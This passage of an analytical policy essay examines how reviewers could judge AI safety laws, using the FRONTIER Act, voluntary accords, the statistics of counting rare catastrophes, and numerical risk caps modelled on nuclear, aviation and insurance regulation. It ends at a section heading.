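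Under the verification section, developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for matters such as failing to hire an auditor, refusing the auditor access or misleading the government, but not merely because a model's risk outweighs its benefits. The government's strongest power over the model itself is an emergency order to suspend or restrict it. That order requires a finding of "imminent" catastrophic risk, so a model could fall short of the standard for years without meeting that condition.

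### What a reviewer of the FRONTIER Act could check

The bill would produce records that a reviewer could use to count licensed auditors, check whether reports arrived on time, follow a recommended fix from one report to the next and look for favourable findings that auditors later withdrew. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. If one auditor passed a model and another, working separately, failed it, the disagreement would be useful evidence about how reliable the verdicts were.

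Establishing whether a model had met the standard would be much harder. As with a cap on risk, neither a catastrophe nor several years without one would show whether it had. Because the definition covers only "foreseeable" risk, an auditor threatened with losing its licence after a disaster could argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The decision to revoke a licence would usually depend on competing estimates of risk.

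The benefits are uncertain too, because the bill does not specify whether they include the developer's profits, how many years to count, or how to weigh a cure for a disease against possible deaths. It also leaves open whether the comparison is with having no model or with the model people already use, a choice that could decide the result when the new model is only slightly better.

Some of this uncertainty would shrink if auditors had to write down their estimates. A later reviewer could then compare the expected benefits with what happened, as Harrington and colleagues did with the forecast costs of older regulations. The bill does not itself require an assessment report to include a figure for either the benefits or the probability of a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation, because the bill lets the office require further material and set minimum requirements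 for assessments.

However, developers and auditors need only keep unredacted reports and supporting material for five years, so the earliest records might be gone by the time of a review ten years after the law took effect. Outside researchers would have to work from redacted versions, since the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom of information requests.

Congress would receive several regular reports, but none would have to address the standard directly. The Under Secretary's yearly report would give anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verification organisations, including their number, capacity and independence from the AI industry. According to Trahan's office, Congress would also receive every emergency order and a report twice a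 year on how the government had used its power to issue them. Members could learn from these reports whether there were enough verification organisations, but might not learn how many models those organisations had failed.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's principles

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Anyone can check in January whether the teams and auditors are in place. But these deadlines concern arrangements inside the companies, so a company could meet all of them without its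 models becoming any safer.

In the same essay, published in November, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. Success on the first three would most naturally mean having the assessments, tests and evaluators in place. No one could judge success on the fifth without first defining the right pace.

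The speed limit is the most specific measure. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with ever less human involvement. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. An inspector with access to a company's records could check precisely whether it had waited, but not whether the wait would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

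Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, might need only six more generations of models. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would add 84 days, and the proposed legal waits would add 12 to 18 months. A company could comply fully with either rule and still only delay the process the rule was meant to prevent.

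Amodei states his overall aim as an outcome, writing that the risks of AI can never be zero but that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He does not put a number on "very small" in that passage, and people differ about what would qualify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but thinks even the best safety practice Anthropic has in mind is "woefully inadequate". If Congress enacted all five principles and every company complied, Mowshowitz and Amodei could still disagree about whether the law had worked.

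They do agree that federal law should leave states free to go further on frontier safety. Amodei's proposal conflicts with the FRONTIER Act on that point.

### Scoring laws on measurability

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework for comparing national AI policies, which covers policy as of August 2026, includes measurability among its 25 criteria. They write that a measurable policy states its objective, identifies a suitable baseline, sets an indicator and a reporting period, and makes an organisation responsible for collecting or publishing the result. An evaluator scores a policy from 1 to 5 on each of quantifiable objectives, data collection and performance metrics.

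The scoring framework gives no country a score for measurability. Its only scores illustrate a different item, legal force, on which the EU and South Korean acts would get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. SB 53 would probably do well on data collection and badly on quantifiable objectives. It would not normally count in a score for the United States, though, because the scoring framework leaves out state laws unless the evaluator decides in advance to include them.

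The scoring rules are weaker than the accompanying description of measurability. None of the three items mentions a baseline, so a policy could get full marks without one. The item on performance metrics concerns how well AI systems meet the policy's objectives, not how well the policy works. Measurability also has little weight in the total. With the default weights, quantifiable objectives account for one ninetieth of the overall score, so a government that went from none to a full set would gain less than 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

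## What can be inferred from the number of catastrophes?

None of these laws and bills puts a number on the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer could count catastrophes instead, as transport ministries count road deaths, but may learn little from the count for decades or centuries, even under a simple statistical model that makes the job easier than it would really be.

### A constant yearly rate

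In the simplest model of rare events, they happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. A rate of 0.1 a year means one event every ten years on average, although the gaps vary a lot. Under this model, a decade without a catastrophe does not change the chance of one next year.

The chance of no events in T years is exp(−rate × T), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing the period into days shows why. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of a catastrophe on any given day is about 1 in 3,650. The chance of avoiding one for ten years, or about 3,650 days in a row, is therefore (1 − 1/3,650)^3,650, which is about 0.37. The formula gives the same answer, since exp(−0.1 × 10) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

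So even if catastrophes happened once a decade on average, more than a third of decades would have none.

### The rule of three

A reviewer can use the formula to work out which rates a period without a catastrophe rules out. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce no catastrophes in that period less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate satisfies exp(−rate × T) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rate × T = 2.996, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three.

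Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper limit on the risk as 3/n, where n is the number of patients. If 300 operations pass without a particular complication, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

Ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with any rate up to 0.3 a year, or three per decade. Ruling out a rate of one per 100 years takes about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out one per 1,000 years takes about 3,000. Records that long exist for natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses data spanning many thousands of years to set an upper bound on the extinction risk from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, but it excludes risks that people create.

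Readers can easily mistake the upper limit for an estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe do not give us reason to expect three in the next ten. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug regulation, where officials use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

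*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95 per cent confidence" attached to the limit means the chance of seeing no events would be at most 5 per cent if the true rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit.

### How long would it take to detect an improvement?

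Suppose a law halves the rate of catastrophes from a known 0.1 a year to 0.05. To avoid crediting a useless law, the reviewer requires a count low enough that it would arise at most 5 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed (a one-sided 5 per cent test). The reviewer also wants a good chance, say 80 per cent, of recognising a law that did halve the rate (the test's power).

If the review takes place after 30 years, the old rate would produce three catastrophes on average, and the chance of none would be exp(−3), just under 5 per cent. The chance of one or none would be about 20 per cent, so the law passes the test only if there are no catastrophes. If the law halved the rate, the average would be 1.5 and the chance of none would be exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, so the law would fail the test almost four times out of five.

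For longer periods, the reviewer needs the chance of exactly k events when m are expected, which is exp(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The reviewer adds up these chances at the old rate, starting from k = 0, and stops before the total exceeds 5 per cent. The last count included is the highest that passes the test. The power is the sum of the chances of the same counts at the new rate.

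| Years of records | Expected catastrophes at the old rate | Expected at half the rate | Highest count that passes | Chance that the successful law passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | None | 0% |
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 29% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 150 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 66% |
| 195 | 19.5 | 9.75 | 12 | 81% |

The reviewer would need nearly 200 years. Even a law that ended catastrophes altogether could not pass the reviewer's test until year 30. If the old rate had been 0.01 a year, every period in the table would be ten times as long.

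These figures are also optimistic, because nobody will know the old rate exactly. If the reviewer had to estimate it by counting catastrophes before the law, the same test would need roughly 350 years of records before the law and another 350 after it.

### The long peace

Historians and political scientists have had a similar argument about war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that their timing was consistent with a constant rate. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and about half as often, once every 12.8 years, from 1940 to 2003.

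This "long peace" is still too short to be statistically significant evidence that the world became less prone to war after 1945, although many people see it as evidence of that. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long with as few large wars. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, that would take only a few decades less.

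Clauset does not rule out a real change, though he thinks it cannot have been dramatic. But *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that identified 1950 and 1965 as possible turning points for wars between states. Researchers with 180 years of data on dozens of wars still disagree, and a reviewer of an AI law will have far less data.

Wars and industrial accidents also differ enormously in size, which a count ignores. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), American operators reported 174 incidents on gas transmission pipelines in populated or otherwise sensitive areas from 2010 to 2022. These cost $1,019 million in total, of which $899 million came from one explosion in San Bruno, California. A rule that prevented half of the other incidents would have cut the count by almost half but the cost by only about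 6 per cent. Similarly, a count of AI incidents that kill more than 50 people gives an event with 60 deaths the same weight as one with a million.

### A catastrophe is stronger evidence than a quiet period

The tests so far measure how surprising the count would be if the law had done nothing. A reviewer can instead use Bayesian inference, starting with a degree of belief in each possible rate of catastrophes and updating it as the years pass.

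Suppose the reviewer thinks the rate of catastrophes is either 0.1 or 0.01 a year and considers the two equally likely. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.5) = 0.607 at the higher rate and exp(−0.05) = 0.951 at the lower one. After five such years, the reviewer's probability for the lower rate rises only from 50 per cent to 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.607), or 61 per cent.

If at least one catastrophe happens in those five years, the reviewer learns much more. The chance of that is 0.393 at the higher rate and 0.049 at the lower one, so the evidence favours the higher rate by about eight to one. The reviewer's belief in the higher rate rises from 50 to 89 per cent. Equally strong evidence for the lower rate would take about 23 years without a catastrophe.

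A legislature should be slow to praise a law after a few years without a catastrophe. One catastrophe, however, would be a good reason to think the risk was high, although it would not prove that the law had failed.

People who disagreed at the start would mostly still disagree after five years without a catastrophe. A sceptic who initially gave the lower rate a 10 per cent probability would have moved to 15 per cent, while an optimist who began at 90 per cent would have reached 93. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are few or absent, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs, including details that people add only to make the mathematics easier.

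Their remedy is to ask assessors only for beliefs they can defend, and then to make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs. Suppose a law's limit is 0.02 a year and an assessor is 50 per cent confident that the rate is 0.01 or lower. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 50 per cent is that the rate is just above 0.02, because a rate that close to the limit is the hardest to detect as a violation. After five years without a catastrophe, the assessor's guaranteed confidence that the limit has been met rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. Zhao and colleagues find that strong evidence from before deployment, such as verification of a safety system, can make such claims feasible for some targets, but that other targets remain too demanding to verify in practice.

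### When there is enough exposure to count

Counting works better when the activity is so common that even a tiny risk produces many events. For example, *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American traffic deaths in 2013 came to 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

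A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, with 80 per cent power, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before they went on sale.

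Safety is easier to measure once many cars are in use. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover 275 million miles in about 50 minutes and 11 billion in about a day and a half. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and its crash records can be compared with those of human drivers.

The RAND formula is unreliable for catastrophes because it approximates their count with a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this approximation as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error is modest in RAND's example, where the cars would have about a hundred fatal accidents. But for a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 catastrophes a year, the formula gives 124 years of observation instead of the 195 needed. A reviewer who stopped after 124 years would have only about a 57 per cent chance of recognising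 the improvement.

The enormous number of tasks that AI systems carry out does little to narrow the estimate of how many catastrophes to expect in a year. Suppose they complete 100 billion tasks in a year without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper limit of three catastrophes per 100 billion tasks. If they do the same amount of work next year, the limit allows three catastrophes, the same number a reviewer would have inferred from one year without a catastrophe. Road deaths are easier to judge by counting because there are so many of them, more than 32,000 in the United States in 2013. An acceptable number of AI catastrophes would be far below one a year, so a reviewer would have almost nothing to count, although near misses might supply extra data.

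### Why AI fits the model badly

The calculations so far assume that the risk is the same every year. Zhao and colleagues note that the constant-rate model suits an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same caution to AI services. A developer can change a model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters or the data it retrieves, and each change can invalidate earlier evidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends rechecking a verified property when later versions inherit or combine earlier changes.

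When the rate varies, the chance of a quiet period depends on the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand in the first year and doubles every year as more capable models appear. Over ten years, the rates add up to 1.023, so the chance of a quiet decade is exp(−1.023), or 36 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe in the eleventh year is 64 per cent, but a reviewer who averaged over the quiet decade would have no warning of this.

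If developers replace their models every year, the reviewer may have only one year of records for the current generation, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of three catastrophes a year. There is little older experience to draw on either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites limited historical experience and rapidly changing deployment as reasons it is hard even to identify what might go wrong.

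A law can make the number of catastrophes less informative about how risky AI development would be without that law. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers whether countries should relax limits on AI development after a period without incidents. He regards such a period as weak evidence that development would be safe without the limits, because the limits were in force at the time.

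The statistical model also assumes that catastrophes are independent, but several companies' AI models may share a weakness that attackers can exploit repeatedly. If catastrophes average 0.1 a year but come in groups of three, a group arrives once every 30 years on average, and the chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 37 to 72 per cent. Counting tasks has the same problem because, as Zhao points out, 2,000 related responses from a model can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

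Attackers might also use models from different developers to cause one catastrophe, perhaps one model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and another to write the code that exploits it. A national count would record a single event, but a reviewer comparing developers would have to decide whether to count it against both. If the reviewer did, adding up the developers' totals would count it twice.

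Finally, the worst events might leave nobody to carry out a review. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom point out that survivors always find that their planet has not yet been destroyed, even if such disasters are common. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people who rely on the historical record therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this bias exists in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

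This dispute matters little for an attack that kills a few hundred people, because many others would survive to investigate it. But anyone reviewing the law will count zero human extinctions, whether the law made extinction very unlikely or people were just lucky.

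## Can a law set an absolute limit on risk and have it checked?

A law can cap the probability of an AI catastrophe even though nobody could check the cap by counting catastrophes. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and insurance companies already set numerical targets for events too rare to count, and check compliance by calculation. Engineers or actuaries model how things could go wrong and estimate how often that would happen, so the check is only as reliable as the model.

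### What a limit has to specify

An absolute risk target has this general form:

> P(harm of at least severity S in period T) ≤ p

In words, the probability that harm at least as bad as S happens within period T must not exceed p. In the sample cap given earlier, S was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, T was one calendar year and p was one in a thousand.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed such limits in several industries. They note that S can be a number of deaths, an amount of money, or an event that could lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of the acquisition is usually easier to estimate than that of the deaths that might follow, but it is harder to decide what probability to tolerate. A limit with a single S ignores how far a disaster exceeds S, as does a simple count of catastrophes.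 For risks to life, regulators often set several pairs of S and p, with a lower p for each larger number of deaths.

The level of p should depend on how many kinds of accident the limit covers. US rocket launch regulators set three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total allowed risk about the same. Similarly, a cap on AI-enabled biological attacks alone would have to be lower than a cap on all AI catastrophes to give the same overall protection.

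Aviation regulators limit risk per hour of flight, and nuclear regulators limit it per year of one reactor's operation. Both allow total risk to grow with the activity, so twice as many reactors may pose twice the risk. A society-wide cap per calendar year would stay fixed, so each use of AI would have to become safer as people used it more. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but they point out that a group could take several years to develop a biological weapon. The law would have to specify whether an attack in 2031, planned with a model released in 2028, counts toward the cap for 2028 or 2031.

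The law also needs a rule for deciding when a model has caused a harm. A court might ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that this test alone would include a huge number of cases in which the model contributed only marginally, and suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects.

### Sharing one limit among five developers

Suppose a law caps the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year for society as a whole, and five companies develop frontier models. If each company could use the whole allowance, the total risk could reach about 1 in 2,000. The regulator therefore gives each developer a fifth of the allowance, or 1 in 50,000. A developer with four models on the market could allow an average of 1 in 200,000 per model.

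The chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the developers' models share the same weaknesses. But the five shares leave out catastrophes caused by stolen models or by companies outside the scheme. They also leave out attacks that need two developers' models together, unless the law assigns that risk to someone. If the regulator held back a fifth of the allowance to cover these risks, each developer's share would fall to 1 in 62,500.

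Equal shares may be unfair, since a company with most of the world's users would get the same allowance as one with a few thousand customers. Shares based on use would reward companies for growing. If a sixth developer entered the market, the regulator would have to cut everyone's share or let the total rise above the cap.

A reviewer could also reach different verdicts on one company and on the country. Suppose four developers each pose a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a fifth poses a risk of 5 in 100,000. The fifth developer's risk is two and a half times its share, but the total is 9 in 100,000, which is within the national cap.

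### How nuclear regulators use a numerical goal

For years, American regulators judged reactors against pessimistic hypothetical accidents without calculating how likely the accidents were. A method for estimating the risk of the country's main type of reactor appeared only in 1975, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

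The method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with an event that could set off an accident. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once every ten years. Its emergency generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and when they fail, the last backup also fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one damaged reactor core every 100,000 years from this sequence of events. Analysts repeat the calculation for every sequence they can identify and add up the results.

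In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical objectives for people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents would be 5 in 10 million a year.

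Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and other factors, so the NRC also uses benchmarks for failures at the reactor itself. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and if it does, the containment building should fail less than 1 time in 10. The staff also spent years trying to define a "large release" of radioactive material, which was supposed to happen less than once in a million years of operation. They gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

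The NRC does not use any of these numbers as a licensing limit. In 1990 the Commission decided that the estimates were still too uncertain for that. Plants must follow detailed regulations on design, testing and operation, and the staff use the numerical goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. The Commission later told its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

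The NRC recently had another chance to make its numerical health objectives binding, when it wrote Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. A draft made them requirements, which became a major point of contention, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*. An NRC table of edits to the draft explains that a paragraph was deleted because it would have "inappropriately" codified the numbers. The Commission meant its goals to apply to reactors generally and not to individual plants. Under the final rule, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to an article on Mondaq. The NRC then asked for comments on a draft guide to acceptable methods, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

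Part 53 does keep a fixed limit on radiation dose. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a person at the edge of the site may receive no more than 25 rem over two hours in a "design-basis accident", a standard accident that the plant must be able to withstand. An engineer can check this without estimating how likely the accident is.

### Aviation and insurance

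In American aviation, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers could not demonstrate that with test flights, so they have to analyse how parts fail and how those failures combine. The limit covers only failures of the aircraft, not every way a flight can end in disaster.

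The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use a much less extreme probability. An insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5 per cent, so its losses should exceed the required capital in only one year in 200. It calculates the amount with a standard formula or with a model of its own that its supervisor has approved. If 1,000 insurers held exactly the required capital, about five a year on average would lose more than that, so a supervisor might notice within several years that the models were badly wrong. But a financial crisis can hit many insurers at once, and calm years provide little evidence of how they would cope with one.

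### How well the models have done

The US safety record is consistent with the NRC's core-damage benchmark but can't confirm it. The United States has had roughly 100 power reactors for about 40 years since the 1986 policy, or about 4,000 reactor-years, with no meltdown. At the benchmark rate, the chance of no meltdown in that time would be 67 per cent. If meltdowns were five times as likely as the benchmark allows, the chance would still be about 14 per cent.

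Accidents have exposed mistakes in how analysts modelled particular failures. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Analysts who multiply the failure rates of separate backups without allowing for a flood that disables all of them will badly underestimate the risk.

Aviation has an excellent overall safety record, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system had acted on faulty sensor readings. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

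In 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave several reasons why risk estimates could not be precise, including poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and inevitable gaps in the analysis. It still thought staff and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and the estimates than without them.

### The case for a limit on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk is more principled than the capability thresholds AI companies use. A capability threshold triggers safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. But the danger also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm and how well prepared society is. A limit on the probability of harm takes all of this into account.

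An absolute limit on risk would also let regulators treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities may accept a far higher chance of mass death from one than from the other without realising it. If the limit used the same units for both, the company could spend its safeguards budget where it would prevent the most harm. Developers could choose their own methods of meeting the limit as the technology changed. If the law fixed the acceptable level in advance, a company could not decide that a risk was acceptable after seeing the estimate.

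Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed much stricter limits for human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the figure for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because anyone who accepts a low limit for a reactor accident should want a far lower one for human extinction.

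Russell adds that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity from AI at 10 per cent, but gives no period for that estimate. Spread evenly over a century, that would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 to a million times Russell's limits. If most of the danger fell in the next decade, the gap would be about ten times larger.

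The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a step towards limits of this kind. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must define measurable tiers, based on capabilities, in advance. A reviewer could check whether a developer had kept to its criteria. But each developer could choose a different level of acceptable risk, and nobody would have set a limit on the combined risk.

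### Early models of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build the risk models that a limit would need. Murray and colleagues break an attack into stages, estimate the risk without AI, and ask experts how an AI model with a given test score would change each part of the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges. The result can take the same form as a legal limit, such as the probability that cyberattacks cause more than a certain amount of damage in a year.

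Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, the risk models indicated that the AI of the time increased the expected damage. Nine human experts gave estimates for one case, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and the researchers used language models as simulated experts for the other eight. When they also used simulated experts on the ransomware case, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, and the gap could be more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

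Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a common minimum standard for AI companies. They calculated that, to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, the developer of a model able to carry out a complete cyberattack would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5 per cent of what an openly available service allows. They chose many of the inputs as illustrations, and the result also depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

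Even a good model of this kind might measure a different risk from the one in the law. Anterola and colleagues added up the expected damage from all attacks over a year, while the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's laws applies only to a single incident.

### When the estimate falls on both sides of the limit

Suppose the law caps the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but experts agree only that it is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The risk could then be anywhere from a hundredth of the legal limit to ten times the limit.

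A reviewer might try to settle the matter by choosing a single figure from the range. Suppose the risk is equally likely to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The verdict then depends on which figure the law tells the reviewer to use.

| Figure compared with the cap | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median (as likely to be too high as too low) | 1 in 32,000 | Within the cap |
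| Mean | 1 in 6,900 | Above the cap |
| 95th percentile (95 per cent likely to be high enough) | 1 in 1,400 | Above the cap |

The mean is higher than the median because the largest possible risks contribute most to the average. The NRC uses means for its goals. A stricter law could require the 95th percentile to be below the cap, which would give developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty as well as the risk. Such a law could also block a model that was probably safe, since in this example there is a two-thirds chance that the true risk is within the cap.

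Waiting for more data would not help much. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Better evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe could help much sooner. If it narrowed the estimated risk to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the reviewer could conclude that the cap had been met, whichever figure the law specified. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers also lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

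### Low estimates and thin records

A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has a strong incentive to underestimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a legal limit would strengthen that incentive, and that a company could exploit the uncertainty while giving its preferred answer "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them could control the final estimate. But small biases would still multiply, so if five assessors each halved the probability of their own step, the final estimate would be 32 times too low.

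The lack of a long failure record is harder to remedy. Reactor operators can count how often generators fail to start, and manufacturers can test parts until they break, but cybercriminals rarely publish failed attacks, and many victims keep quiet about successful ones. Murray and colleagues also point out that their method is hard to apply to a type of attack that has never happened, because there is no existing rate for AI to increase.

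Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with sabotage, which the NRC left out of its safety goals in 1983 because there was "no basis for measuring risk" in such cases. Many of the AI catastrophes that legislators worry about would also be deliberate attacks, and the attackers would adapt to developers' safeguards. A nuclear-style limit for AI would therefore have to cover a kind of risk that the NRC thought it couldn't measure.

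Defenders of a limit can reply that it need not apply directly to developers. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and only as one consideration until risk estimates improve. That would resemble the nuclear approach, in which regulators use the number to guide the rules that plants follow. A regulator could decide which capabilities would push the risk above 1 in 10,000 without extra safeguards, and then require those safeguards for any model with those capabilities.

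Capability tests also leave some uncertainty, though much less. Anterola and colleagues propose one threshold based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model had completed before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. More attempts would narrow that range within weeks. A reviewer could then check fairly easily whether developers had respected the threshold, but would still need a risk model to judge whether it was set at the right level.

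### Who has accepted the risk?

Some people object to the limit itself, even if the risk could be measured well. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's warning that the companies' race could risk human extinction. The people who would die have not agreed to that risk, and a legal limit could make it look as though they had. Limiting the risk of extinction to 1 in 10,000 a year would permit an expected 800,000 deaths a year in a population of eight billion, though the limit can sound cautious. Russell's limits would reduce that to between 8 and 80.

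Expected deaths may not be the right measure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if an assessment combines probability with severity, the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, however small its probability. A cap on probability alone avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the number. Other industries offer little guidance because their limits vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite annual limits on acceptable risk ranging from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

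Koessler and colleagues reply that AI companies already decide how much risk to impose on everyone else whenever they release a model, usually without stating a figure. The researchers consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set a limit. A legislature that wanted the public's agreement could consult people before choosing the limit, as the NRC did when it developed its safety goals.

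## Can a law promise improvement, and compared with what?

Legislators who set an improvement goal don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they do have to choose a baseline. The main candidates are a past year, a projection of what would have happened without the law, the performance of people doing the same work, and the risk that would exist without a particular model. The risk a model adds to that last baseline is called its "marginal risk". The same figures can look like success or failure depending on the baseline.

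### Thirty incidents, four baselines

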